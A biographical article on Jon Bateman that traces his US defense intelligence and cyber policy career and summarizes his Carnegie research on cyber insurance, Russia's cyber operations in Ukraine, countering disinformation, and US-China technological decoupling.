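# Jon Bateman: from US defense intelligence to technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment

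## Career: the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and Carnegie

Jon Bateman is an American analyst of technology and national security. He is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and one of the two directors of its Technology and International Affairs Program. He also hosts Carnegie's podcast *The World Unpacked* and teaches at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. Earlier he worked in the US Department of Defense as an intelligence analyst on Iran, a cyber policy official, and finally a speechwriter and analyst for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US military officer. At Carnegie he has written on cyber insurance, Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, disinformation, AI, and "decoupling", the deliberate reduction of American and Chinese dependence on each other's technology.

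He has a BA from Johns Hopkins University and a JD from Harvard Law School. The main sources for his later career are two short Carnegie Endowment staff profiles, both titled *Jon Bateman*. The older one, which must date from 2024 or later because it lists a 2024 publication, has a phrase or two on each government job. The 2026 version shortens those phrases. Neither gives a year for any government post, though other sources limit the possible dates.

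### Three jobs in the Department of Defense

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the Pentagon agency that analyzes foreign militaries and governments for US commanders and policymakers. Bateman led teams there that assessed Iran's senior leadership, decision-making, internal stability and cyber activities. Only the cyber activities are a technical subject. The rest is traditional political intelligence, which involves working out who holds power in a closed government, how those people reach decisions, and whether their own population might overthrow them. The 2026 profile describes him only as "a senior intelligence analyst" and doesn't mention Iran or that he led teams.

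*Who's Running Iran?* (Bateman and Sadjadpour, 2026) is a podcast conversation recorded on 5 March 2026, less than a week after US and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In it, Bateman recalled that when he was "a young intelligence officer", he relied on the writings of Karim Sadjadpour, an Iran scholar at Carnegie. He said he had never imagined that "a decade later, all my intelligence targets would be dead." This suggests that he worked on Iran somewhere around the mid-2010s.

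The Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) is the civilian staff that makes policy for the department. Moving there from DIA is a substantial change because a DIA analyst is supposed only to describe what Iran is doing, while an OSD official helps decide what US forces may do in response. Carnegie credits Bateman with "developing several key policies and organizations for military cyber operations" but does not name them.

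In March 2019, an assistant secretary of defense testified to Congress that the cyber side of the job involved advising the secretary, developing and carrying out the department's cyber strategy, and coordinating with other agencies (Department of Defense, 2019). Kate Charlet, an acting deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, also handled guidance on developing cyber capabilities and relations with foreign partners, according to The Cipher Brief's *Kate Charlet*.

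Bateman's post was presumably some way below hers. The research company NSI gave his title as "director for cyber strategy implementation" in a speaker's biography attached to its *US-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), whereas Carnegie now gives it as "a director for cyber strategy". Implementing a strategy means turning its aims into instructions and units, which fits Carnegie's phrase about policies and organizations better than writing the strategy would.

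He discussed how such decisions work in The World Unpacked's *Iran's Cyber War*, an interview from the summer of 2019. He said the major change of the preceding decade was the growth of US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. Before that, the United States had used cyber weapons as covert action. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel. Such operations took years to prepare, and the intelligence agencies spent most of their time, in his words, "watching and waiting". A military command can run more operations and is readier to do damage at short notice. But an attack exposes the hidden access that made it possible. The victim investigates and closes the hole, and the attacker may lose a source of intelligence along with the weapon. Officials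 therefore have to weigh the immediate effect they want against the months of work needed to regain access.

Bateman's last government job was as a special assistant to General Joseph Dunford, the Marine who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chairman commands no forces, and his influence lies in his advice. By law he advises the president, the secretary of defense and the other members of the National Security Council, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No Change to Chairman's Status as Senior Military Adviser, Officials Say* set out during Dunford's term. Bateman was the chairman's "first civilian speechwriter", according to the Carnegie Endowment. He was also lead analyst in Dunford's in-house think tank, a small staff that works on problems for the chairman outside the usual paperwork channels.

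It is unclear whether "first" means the first civilian to write for any chairman or only for Dunford. Military officers also hold the job. The Atlantic Council's *Jennifer Walters* profiles a later lead speechwriter, an Air Force major and former tanker pilot with more than a hundred combat sorties. The speechwriter's work appears under the general's name. *Selected Works of General Dunford* includes Senate testimony, remarks at Harvard and at a conference of foreign defense chiefs, and a journal article on allies as the country's "strategic center of gravity". Bateman may have drafted some of it, but nobody outside the office could say which parts.

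Dunford served from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2019, according to the cover of his *Selected Works of General Joseph F. Dunford, Jr., USMC*, so Bateman's time with him fell within those four years. In *What Trump Really Wants From China* (Bateman and Wyne, 2026), a conversation with the foreign policy analyst Ali Wyne, Bateman said the Pentagon he worked in was building a military for low-intensity conflicts in the Middle East and then wearing it out there. China had no such commitments, he said, and could restructure its forces for future wars, including a possible one over Taiwan.

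### The move to Carnegie

A think tank like Carnegie covers many of the same subjects as DIA or OSD, but its scholars publish what they find, have no access to classified material through their work, and speak for themselves, since Carnegie takes no institutional position on the policies they discuss. In *Iran’s Cyber Threat*, a Carnegie report of January 2018, for example, Anderson and Sadjadpour wrote about Iranian hacking, which Bateman's DIA teams had studied in secret. They drew on data from DomainTools, a commercial internet-records company, and on cases that Iranian human rights groups and activists brought to them. Such evidence is usually thinner than a government's, but outsiders can examine and challenge it.

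Bateman had moved to Carnegie by the summer of 2019. Jen Psaki, then a colleague there, interviewed him in *Iran's Cyber War*, introducing him as a Carnegie fellow and remarking that he was no longer in government. The episode is undated, but the two discuss that summer's British and Iranian ship seizures and a US cyberattack on Iranian missile systems that the press had reported at the end of June. The cyberattack was part of the confrontation that Loudermilk (2019) analyzed on 9 July in *Iran Crisis Moves Into Cyberspace*. Bateman therefore left the chairman's staff before Dunford retired.

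Bateman's first position at Carnegie was in the Cyber Policy Initiative, part of the technology program. When a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, reporters looked for people who knew both Iran and hacking, and Bateman was one of the few. They still cited his government work as his credential. C4ISRNET's *‘They’re going to want bloodshed’* quoted him at length as DIA's former senior analyst for Iran, and AFP's *US girds for cyber threats from Iran as military clash fears ebb* (2020) called him a former Pentagon intelligence official.

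Bateman became a senior fellow around the time Carnegie published his report on US-China decoupling, a subject that went well beyond cyber operations, on 25 April 2022. *What does the future of US-China decoupling look like?*, a US-China Business Council podcast interview about the new report, still described him as a fellow in the Cyber Policy Initiative. By 27 May, Schneider (2022) was calling him "a newly minted senior fellow" in another interview about the report, on the podcast *ChinaTalk*.

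NSI's December 2022 biography of Bateman lists only his senior fellowship, but both Carnegie profiles list him as co-director, so he was appointed sometime between the end of 2022 and 2026. He shares the post with Arthur Nelson. Charlet, the former acting deputy assistant secretary, ran the program before him and had also come from Pentagon cyber policy.

The program works on AI, the information environment (how people get and spread information, including false information), cybersecurity, and biotechnology. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs*, it chose these subjects because they are central to world affairs, policy can still change their course, and they lack good independent analysis. Alicia Wanless directs the information environment project, Scott Singer co-directs an initiative on AI in China, and Anton Leicht studies the political economy of AI.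 Alejandro Mayorkas, a former secretary of homeland security, is a visiting scholar. Bateman's 2026 profile describes him as overseeing this team, and he also writes research of his own.

Carnegie also says that more than a century of independence protects the program from capture by industry or government. This is best read as a claim about who controls the work, since several of the program's staff, including one of its directors, are former officials and may bring a government point of view. The program also says its reputation for discretion lets it bring rival parties together in private, and a former official's contacts are presumably useful for that.

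Carnegie is paying increasing attention to AI. Baer (2026) writes in *Mission over Model* that several Carnegie scholars study AI's effects on trade, security, regulation and development, and that all of them now have to think about how it will affect their own jobs.

### Teaching and the podcast

At the end of the 2019 interview, Psaki told Bateman, "I feel like you need to teach a class or something on the side." He now teaches at Georgetown, though Carnegie's profile doesn't list the course or the year he started.

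Bateman also hosts the Carnegie Endowment's podcast *The World Unpacked*, as Psaki once did. The show's archive includes a 2024 episode, hosted by Sophia Besch, in which he returned as a guest to discuss President Biden's tariffs on China. Another Carnegie scholar, Isaac Kardon, was still hosting on 6 August 2025, according to the show's podcast directory entry, and Bateman had taken over by November. The podcast came out every two weeks under Besch and is now weekly. It is billed as free-wheeling conversation with "insiders, intellectuals, and iconoclasts".

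Bateman's remarks as a host may not reflect his own views, because he tries out hypotheses to get a reaction, though he often says when he is doing so. When he talks about his own past, however, he speaks from experience, and the Iran episode in particular contains a good deal about how analysts work.

### Reading a foreign leadership

Schneider's list of topics for the 2022 *ChinaTalk* interview included why intelligence analysts find it so difficult to predict what a foreign leader will do. Bateman's conversation with Sadjadpour four years later included an example of this difficulty. Khamenei was dead, and reports named his son Mojtaba as the likely successor. Bateman said this surprised him, because a regime fighting for survival ought to worry about its legitimacy with the public, and Mojtaba represented continuity more plainly than any other candidate. He suggested that the insiders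 perhaps felt secure at home and cared more about elite politics.

Sadjadpour read the same fact the other way. In his view, the elder Khamenei had been obsessed with the fall of the Soviet Union and had concluded that Gorbachev's reforms caused it. Men who believe that will refuse to compromise out of fear. One would expect either a confident regime or a terrified one to choose the son, so an analyst can't tell from the choice alone which kind this is. He needs to know the leaders' theory of politics, which is the hardest thing to observe from outside.

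Bateman's questions about internal stability also seem to reflect his professional background. Sadjadpour had estimated that 80 to 85 percent of Iranians oppose the regime, and Bateman asked how many of them were merely resigned and how many would take personal risks. Sadjadpour replied that even great revolutions seldom involve more than a tenth of the population. He recalled a man with family in the regime telling him that depth of support matters more than breadth. If 15 or 20 percent will kill and die for the government, a hostile majority may not be enough to topple it, and even an honest opinion poll would largely miss how committed each side is.

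Bateman was also wary of exiles as sources. His generation grew up around the Iraq War, and he brought up Ahmed Chalabi, the Iraqi exile whose picture of his country misled many in Washington. He asked whether Reza Pahlavi, son of the last shah, was a similar case. Sadjadpour granted that diaspora politics tend to be more radical because exiles don't bear the consequences, but he thought Pahlavi probably had proportionally more support inside Iran than outside it. He offered no survey to support this.

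Bateman's forecasts about Iran have a mixed record. In the 2019 interview he found a pattern in its cyberattacks. Iran used each one to retaliate for a specific harm, and chose the target to send a message. It hit American banks as sanctions began to hurt its finances, and wiped data at the Las Vegas Sands casino company after the owner, Sheldon Adelson, called for a nuclear detonation in the Iranian desert as a warning. After Soleimani's death, Bateman told C4ISRNET that Iran's choice of target was difficult to predict, because it would want to inflict a psychological penalty and could do so through any vulnerable target that allowed it. He also warned that full-blown war was possible. Two weeks later, when the fear of a military clash had receded, he told AFP not to assume that everything was over.

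When a much larger war came in 2026, Bateman admitted in its first week that Iran's retaliation had killed far fewer people than he had expected after years of talk about its missile arsenal. That was an early impression, but such an error is to be expected when analysts can count missiles more easily than they can judge how well a government will use them.

Bateman is more confident about attribution, the work of identifying who carried out a cyberattack, and his reasoning again reflects his intelligence background. Investigators look at the code and infrastructure an attacker reuses, his working hours, the language of his keyboard, and whether the choice of victims makes sense for a particular country. Bateman said in 2019 that these clues are useful but that a careful attacker can fake them. Governments can also draw on secret intelligence. If they intercept a call in which a hacker describes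 the attack before it happens, the technical argument hardly matters. But they seldom publish such evidence, because they would lose the source, so the public debate relies largely on the weaker clues.

The work also affected the people who did it. Bateman recalled a colleague on the Iran account who had a joking name for the time of year when the regime's forces went after Kurdish fighters. He said this taught him something about the regime's brutality and about "the brutalization of their own mental space" among those who watch it for a living.

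Bateman has also tried to examine the United States as an adversary would, a habit he shares with other intelligence analysts. When Psaki asked what he wished members of Congress knew about cyberattacks, he answered that many in Washington believe the United States only ever suffers them, because they consider American intelligence operations benign and don't count them. A foreign official who discovers American code in his network cannot tell whether it is there for routine spying or to prepare an attack, so he has every reason to build up his own cyber forces in case it is the latter.

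## Cyberattacks and disinformation: what the evidence showed

Three of Jon Bateman's Carnegie studies, from 2020, 2022 and 2024, each examine a digital threat that worried governments and companies, including how much harm it does and what can be done about it. The 2020 study is about insurance, where the difficulty of attributing a cyberattack can determine who bears a billion-dollar loss.

### NotPetya and the war exclusion

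In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that destroys data, through Ukrainian tax software. It spread to hundreds of organizations in dozens of countries and cost them an estimated $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed at least $1.3 billion, and the food company Mondelez lost at least $100 million. Several of their insurers refused to pay, citing the war exclusion, a clause that denies payment for losses from war or hostile state action. Bateman (2020) argued in *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* that insurers should stop using this clause for cyberattacks, and he drafted two new clauses to replace it.

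The claims surprised the insurers partly because they came under policies that were not written with hacking in mind. Dedicated cyber insurance had low limits, and in a *Harvard Business Review* article Bateman (2020) estimated that it covered 3 percent of NotPetya's worldwide damage. Merck and Mondelez therefore turned to general property policies, which covered all kinds of hazard without mentioning cyberattacks. The war exclusion gave the insurers grounds to contest the claims, since it applied to any "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace as well as war.

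An insurer that invokes the clause has to identify the attackers, show that they acted for a state, and show that what they did was hostile or warlike, and it can fail at any of these steps. The security company FireEye concluded that one Chinese hacking group, APT41, spies for the state and also steals for its own profit, so identifying the group doesn't show whether the state ordered a particular attack. Intent is also hard to prove because, as Bateman said in 2019, spying and preparing an attack look much the same to the victim.

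Even a good attribution of a cyberattack may not convince a jury. The US Justice Department published a 179-page indictment of a North Korean over the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, but some Sony executives still doubted that North Korea was responsible. The NotPetya attack was an easier case than most because seven governments blamed Russia in coordinated statements. But governments say nothing publicly about most attacks, and Bateman thought large insurance claims should not depend on whether they comment.

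He also thought the clause excluded the wrong things. Insurers exclude war because it can ruin many policyholders at once, but state hackers usually steal data from one company at a time, which an insurer can afford. Companies buy cyber insurance largely for fear of such hackers, so a broad exclusion removes the cover they most want. A criminal gang could also cause losses on NotPetya's scale, and he wrote that a faulty software update could too. The war exclusion would not protect insurers from either. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

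Bateman's first replacement clause excludes catastrophes, whoever causes them. It applies when a cyber incident seriously disrupts services essential to life or to the functioning of society, such as the water supply. NotPetya would not qualify. The second clause excludes all cyber losses on computers physically inside an area of major combat, whoever causes them. Bateman tested both clauses on eight scenarios. If Russia released a second NotPetya, insurers would owe nothing for machines in Ukraine but would have to pay for those elsewhere. If a ransomware gang attacked a company's Syrian office, the company might get nothing, even if the gang had no interest in the war. That seems hard on the company, but it avoids a lawsuit about who the gang was working for.

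The main objection to this scheme is its cost. Private insurers would accept liability for most attacks as large as NotPetya, and losses from a worse attack could reach $193 billion, according to one industry model. Bateman thought governments might have to share the risk, as some already do for terrorism. The catastrophe clause is also vague. The CrowdStrike failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in several countries, but many services recovered within a day or so, and lawyers could dispute whether it was serious enough for the clause to apply.

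The NotPetya lawsuits ended without a trial over who was behind the attack. Mondelez settled with its insurer in the autumn of 2022. Merck won in a New Jersey trial court in December 2021 and again on appeal in May 2023. The appeals court held that the war exclusion applied only to military action, and that an attack on a supplier of accounting software to ordinary businesses did not qualify, whether or not a government launched it. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

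Bateman had warned that the parties might settle and leave the law unclear, and outside New Jersey they largely did. He had expected the meaning of "hostile or warlike" to be at least as hard to litigate as attribution, but it proved easier. The judges read the phrase narrowly, in line with older American rulings he had cited.

In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its insurers that stand-alone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude losses from war, and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. The policies must also say whether they cover computers outside the affected country, and how the parties will decide which state was responsible. The damage threshold resembles Bateman's catastrophe clause, but Lloyd's kept the attribution requirement that he wanted to drop. Under model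 clauses from the market's trade association in November 2021, attribution depended first on whether the government of the country where the computers were located had blamed another state. The clauses therefore relied on official statements that, as Bateman had pointed out, governments seldom make.

### Russian cyber operations in Ukraine

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many Western observers expected all-out cyberattacks, and American officials feared another NotPetya, as the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) recounts. Ten months later, in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) asked what the cyberattacks Russia did carry out had achieved for its army. He thought other analysts were judging the attacks by different standards. Skeptics pointed out that hackers had failed to paralyze Ukraine, which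 is a very demanding test. Their opponents pointed to any sign that hackers and troops were working together, even if it achieved little.

Bateman divided the operations into two kinds. Cyber "fires", a term from military doctrine, disrupt, destroy or manipulate data or systems. Intelligence collection, which most commentators had ignored, uses hacking to gather information. He then asked what each kind had added to the use of missiles, artillery, radio jamming, drones and human spies. He also had to assume that undiscovered attacks were not vastly more effective than the known ones. That assumption is reasonable for attacks that cut power, which people notice, but much less certain for spying.

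Russia's destructive cyberattacks were extraordinary by peacetime standards. Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, counted twenty-two organizations that faced destructive attacks in the first week. The rate then fell to about three attacks a week, and by mid-April to one. In the first four months, Russia carried out roughly 50 destructive cyberattacks and 3,654 missile strikes. Bateman acknowledged that these totals don't prove much, because a missile and a deleted database are hard to compare.

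His comparison by type of target is more persuasive. By May, cyberattacks had caused five major disruptions at Ukrainian internet and telephone providers, while physical strikes and wartime financial trouble had caused twenty-one. Hackers failed in both attempts to disrupt the electricity supply, while missiles and drones disrupted it repeatedly. In early November, President Zelensky said that recent strikes had left 4.5 million people without power.

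The Russian cyberattack most likely to have had a military effect hit Viasat, an American satellite company, an hour before the invasion. It disabled thousands of modems in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The Ukrainian military was a customer, but a senior Ukrainian cyber official said it used Viasat only as a backup and that its landlines kept working. Commanders around Kyiv, however, remembered losing contact with their front-line soldiers, which they blamed on jamming. Bateman concluded that the hack had plausibly made the communication problems worse, though nobody had confirmed it.

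On 11 March, a destructive program struck a government agency in the city of Dnipro on the same day as the first major air strikes there. Bateman considered this perhaps the best evidence of coordination since the first day of the war. In the best case for Russia, he reasoned, the loss of data might have slowed the emergency services and contributed to one death. But the strikes were probably meant to prepare for a ground assault on Dnipro that Russia never had the forces to attempt, so even perfect coordination would have gained it nothing.

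Spying was probably the hackers' main activity. The Ukrainian authorities counted 242 information-gathering operations in the first four months and 56 that disrupted systems, though they could not clearly classify another 498. Bateman found little sign that the spying helped Russia's army. Missiles hit Vinnytsia's airport two days after hackers entered a government network in the city, but anyone could have located the airport's control towers on a satellite image. Field researchers found that Russian artillery relied mainly on drones to find its targets. Russia had also spied on Ukraine heavily before the war and still badly misjudged Ukraine's will to fight. Bateman thought the problem was Russia's analysis and decision-making, which more stolen data would not have fixed.

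Bateman concluded that cyber fires may have helped modestly in the opening days and did negligible damage afterward. Some other armed forces call cyberspace a fifth "domain" of war, alongside land, sea, air and space. Bateman told SC Media that the term could be useful in doctrine but misleads leaders if they assume cyberspace matters as much as the other four.

In April 2022, David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO intelligence officials, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that cyber operations were Russia's biggest military success of the war so far. They called the view that Russia had done little in cyberspace "a dangerous misdiagnosis" and said that preconceptions about cyberwar had kept analysts from seeing a coordinated campaign. They also wrote that no single domain decides a war, which few skeptics would deny. Their disagreement with Bateman is partly about timing. They were writing about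 the first weeks of the war, when Bateman too thought the hackers might have helped, but he had another eight months of decline to consider.

Microsoft's reports in 2022 described Russian hacking as skillful and historically important, and said it sometimes accompanied physical attacks on the same targets. Its main statistical evidence was that heavy hacking and heavy fighting tended to occur in the same provinces. Bateman counted fifteen provinces where the two matched and nine where they didn't, while tossing a coin for each province would produce about twelve matches. Microsoft itself found only "limited operational impact" from the destructive attacks.

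More than a year and a half into the war, CNA (2023), an American defense research organization, found that experts still had no clear consensus on how to assess the evidence. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, reached a conclusion close to Bateman's. It predicted that commanders would launch fewer critical cyberattacks on military targets than people expected, because the effects are so uncertain.

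The most serious challenge to Bateman's account came in December 2023, when Russian hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million customers lost service, some of them for days. The attack did more harm to civilian communications than any in his study, and it showed that the hackers had not permanently run out of capacity. A Ukrainian security official said it had little effect on the armed forces, which used other systems, so it is stronger evidence against Bateman's account of a decline in cyberattacks than against his judgment of their military value.

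### Ten ways to counter disinformation

The effects of disinformation, false or misleading content spread to deceive, are even harder to measure than those of a cyberattack. In *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021) summarized a Princeton team's review of 82 studies, which found that propaganda can change beliefs and behavior. But only one study tested policymakers' greatest fear, that a foreign government would use social media to sway voters in a democracy, and it found no effect.

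In a companion summary, *Measuring the Efficacy of Influence Operations Countermeasures*, Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021) reported that the same project had found 223 sound studies of countermeasures, most of them about fact-checking. Researchers used surveys, laboratories or simulated social media in 87 percent of the studies and measured what people did online in only 2 percent.

Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, tried to turn this uneven research into advice. Dean Jackson, the co-author, had been an investigator for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. They began with nearly two dozen common proposals and kept ten that bore directly on disinformation and that researchers could plausibly test. For each they asked how much is known about it, how effective it seems, and how easily it scales. Bateman and Jackson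 (2024), in *Key Takeaways From Countering Disinformation Effectively*, gave these ratings:

| Intervention | How much is known | How effective it seems | How easily it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting local journalism | Modest | Significant | Difficult |
| Media literacy education | Significant | Significant | Difficult |
| Fact-checking | Significant | Modest | Modest |
| Labeling social media content | Modest | Modest | Easy |
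| Counter-messaging (persuasive campaigns against false stories) | Modest | Modest | Difficult |
| Cybersecurity for elections and campaigns | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Statecraft, deterrence and disruption (such as sanctions or cyber operations) | Modest | Limited | Modest |
| Removing networks of fake accounts | Limited | Modest | Modest |
| Reducing data collection and targeted ads | Modest | Limited | Difficult |
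| Changing recommendation algorithms | Limited | Significant | Modest |

Fact-checking, for example, scored well on knowledge because they could draw on nearly 200 articles published since 2013. These generally show that correcting a specific false claim makes people less likely to believe it. An early fear that corrections backfire and strengthen belief in the falsehood has not held up well. One of the political scientists who first described this effect later helped show that it is rare.

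Bateman and Jackson rated correcting false claims as only modestly effective, because changing people's beliefs often doesn't change their attitudes or behavior. Voters may accept that a politician lied and support him anyway, and people who learn the truth about a disease don't always become more willing to take a vaccine. In one experiment, replacing a false explanation with a true one worked much better than just denying the false one, even when strong evidence supported the denial. Many of the subjects were students or paid online volunteers, who may pay more attention to a correction than people scrolling through a feed.

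The evidence on whether fact-checking can scale was mixed. Researchers at Duke University counted more than 400 active fact-checking projects in over 100 countries in 2023, so the work is clearly affordable. But inventing a falsehood takes less time than refuting it, and fact-checkers have to choose which claims to pursue and then get the correction to the people who saw the original.

None of the ten interventions earned the top rating on all three questions. The authors therefore recommended a portfolio combining quick measures such as fact-checking and labels with slower, costlier ones such as local journalism and media literacy. They thought the slower measures got too little attention. They also doubted that generative AI would transform the problem, since repetition and group loyalty often influence belief more than a fake's realism does.

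Some of the effectiveness ratings deserve caution. There is strong evidence that the decline of local newspapers has damaged civic knowledge and trust, but nobody had directly tested whether reviving them would reduce disinformation. The high rating for changing algorithms likewise rests mostly on evidence that algorithms do harm. When academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, they detected no change in political polarization.

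Several critics, whom the guide discusses at length, make the more basic objection that the whole field exaggerates its subject. They call the disinformation crisis a moral panic among educated elites who have lost control of public debate and blame manipulation for it. They also say the term is vague enough to cover any opinion its user dislikes. Bateman and Jackson accepted much of this but kept the term "begrudgingly", arguing that there are clear and damaging cases, such as the false claim that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. This answers the complaint about the term but does less to answer the doubt about how much disinformation influences people. Bateman and Jackson acknowledged that countermeasures are needed only to the extent that it changes what people think or do.

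A later study, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, used data from Meta on 49 deceptive networks and found that ordinary users accounted for most of the networks' reach by resharing posts. This complicates the guide's suggestion that platforms' removals of fake accounts get more attention than they deserve. The networks reached a large audience, but much of it came through real people whose accounts a platform would have no reason to remove. According to the study, the people who see such posts also differ from those who don't, which makes it easy to mistake those differences for the posts' effects.

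In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking program, which had paid outside organizations to assess posts, and replace it with notes written and rated by users. X already had such a system, and the guide had said only that it merited further study. The guide had rated labels the easiest measure to scale, largely because the major platforms had already adopted them, but Meta's decision showed that a company could quickly withdraw that support.

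## US–China technological decoupling: the 2022 report and its aftermath

When Bateman turned to China, he worried as much about the harm the United States might do to itself as about the harm China might do. By 2020 the Trump administration was cutting Chinese companies off from American technology, and the pandemic had made Americans uneasy about buying masks and gloves from a rival. In *On Decoupling*, a short commentary from that September, Bateman (2020) objected to the metaphor of "decoupling" because it suggests unplugging a cable. He wrote that the two countries' technologies are connected through webs that span the world economy, and that nobody can separate them without breaking many of those connections.

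Bateman listed four questions that he thought American leaders were avoiding. The first was whether they wanted to make the United States richer and safer or to contain China. These aims can conflict, since cutting off chips to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei also hurts the American chip industry. The second was how many technologies to restrict. A short list might miss goods with both civilian and military uses, while a long one might slow American innovation or end trade with China altogether. The third was whether the free market could out-innovate China or the government needed to direct and fund technology itself. The fourth was which countries would join in and what Washington would offer them. Bateman didn't answer these questions in 2020, and said only that it was wrong to go on without a strategy or a real debate.

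### Three camps and a plan to buy time

Bateman published his answers in April 2022 in a book-length report, *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (Bateman 2022), which sorted the American debate into three camps. "Restrictionists" think technology ties mostly benefit Beijing and want to cut them drastically before China becomes dominant. Senator Tom Cotton, for example, proposed sanctions amounting to a "death sentence" for China's leading companies. To show that military officers often lean this way, Bateman cited his former boss, General Dunford, who said in 2019 that he was concerned that American technology firms working in China indirectly helped its army. "Cooperationists", including many businesses, some internet pioneers and some progressives, think the ties mostly benefit the United States and that Washington exaggerates the threat. "Centrists" see benefits and drawbacks on both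 sides. They want a few precise restrictions, agreed with allies, and much more investment at home.

Bateman is a centrist. He admitted that the scheme was crude, and it makes centrists look somewhat better than the others, but his case for their strategy doesn't depend on the labels. He thought the government should gain time because nobody knows what China will want in twenty years or what AI will do to the world economy. Spending on research, education and supply chains, which he called "offense", is useful whether the two countries later separate or keep trading, but it takes years to produce results. Restrictions, or "defense", work quickly, so he thought the government should use them where China is close to a large and lasting advantage, to delay that advantage until the investments take effect.

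He also feared that Washington would lose control of the process. In July 2020 the Justice Department announced charges against six Chinese researchers for hiding ties to China's military. More than a thousand other researchers reportedly then left the country, which officials had not expected, and prosecutors eventually dropped five of the six cases. Companies and foreign governments might likewise cut ties early to avoid being caught by the next American rule. China might retaliate, perhaps by restricting rare earths, metals that many technologies require and that it nearly monopolizes. American politicians also find restrictions on China much easier to impose than to lift.

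The number of Chinese companies on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before sending them American goods, had already quadrupled in four years, according to the report's official summary, *Key Takeaways from “U.S.-China Technological ‘Decoupling’”* (2022). In that summary, Bateman advised fine-tuning the existing restrictions without dramatically adding to them.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote the report's foreword. He said that people in Washington usually told him they favored some separation from China, but that he couldn't tell whether they meant cutting 15 percent of the ties or 85 percent. He praised the report warmly but disagreed with it about military AI. Bateman had argued that the military importance of AI might be overestimated, or at least that AI-driven warfare was a long way off, and Schmidt wrote that he would bet against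 that. His disagreement is more informative than his praise, because his philanthropic organization, Schmidt Futures, had helped pay for the report's production and distribution.

### How a restriction passes or fails

Bateman identified nine objectives behind American restrictions. Five concern national security: keeping a military edge, and limiting Chinese espionage, sabotage, influence operations and repression. Two are economic: countering unfair practices such as the theft of intellectual property, and leading in strategic industries. The last two, gaining leverage in other negotiations and shaping American opinion, have little to do with technology. He examined the objectives separately because they can conflict. For example, turning away Chinese graduate students may reduce technology theft, but it also deprives American laboratories of skilled workers.

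For strategic industries, he suggested judging a technology by its economic value, by how easily a market leader could defend its position, and by how soon China might lock in a lead. Equipment for 5G mobile networks met all three criteria. Countries were spending heavily on it, they would keep what they bought for many years, and most would choose a supplier within a few years. Smartphones did not qualify because market shares shift gradually and no country is likely to capture the market for good.

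Semiconductors are a harder case. They are among the world's most valuable traded goods, and almost every modern industry needs them. A lead in making them is also easier to defend than a lead in software, because a rival has to master physical machinery and trade secrets as well as ideas. But most experts in 2022 thought China was about a decade behind the United States and its allies in key parts of chip design and manufacturing, and it was not close to dominating the industry. American chip companies also earned much of their revenue in China and used it to fund research.

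Bateman therefore treated parts of the chip industry differently. He supported American pressure on the Netherlands to withhold extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and would have helped China make chips of the 7-nanometer generation and the newer 5-nanometer one. He also supported licenses to sell Huawei ordinary chips for cars. He favored closer scrutiny of Chinese citizens working at American chip companies in principle, but found this harder to judge. These distinctions are sensible, but they don't quite follow from the urgency criterion. If China was a decade behind, the lithography ban was meant to stop it from catching up, which is a broader aim than preventing imminent Chinese dominance. A restrictionist could use the same reasoning to justify much broader restrictions.

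Bateman proposes a stricter procedure for military technology. The Pentagon would use its classified war plans, such as those for defending Taiwan, to identify which new Chinese capability would most increase the chance of American failure. Intelligence analysts would judge whether China could field it and whether it would need foreign technology to do so. Regulators would then assess whether a restriction would work, and the National Security Council would weigh the economic and diplomatic costs.

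Swarms of cheap drones might pass the first step, since they could overwhelm an aircraft carrier. But China builds most of its drones without American help. The United States might be able to control the short-range radios that let drones coordinate, but probably not the software, much of which draws on published research. The consumer electronics company Xiaomi did not pass the first step. In the last days of Trump's first term, the Pentagon put it on a list of Chinese military companies, partly because the company planned to invest in 5G and AI, as most large technology companies did. A federal judge blocked the decision after the Pentagon failed to identify any technology that Xiaomi had passed to China's government.

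Bateman was more concerned about US policy on supercomputers, which help engineers design nuclear weapons and missiles but are also used for weather forecasting and medical research. The United States had long sold them to China on condition that its military didn't use them. Once China began building its own, Washington put nearly all the major organizations in the Chinese industry on the Entity List. Bateman saw the practical logic, but he pointed out that the United States now in effect opposed Chinese supercomputing as a whole and had never publicly discussed the change.

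### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, less than six months after the report appeared, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment rules covered tools for making processors as old as the 14- and 16-nanometer generations, which were older than the ones Bateman had discussed.

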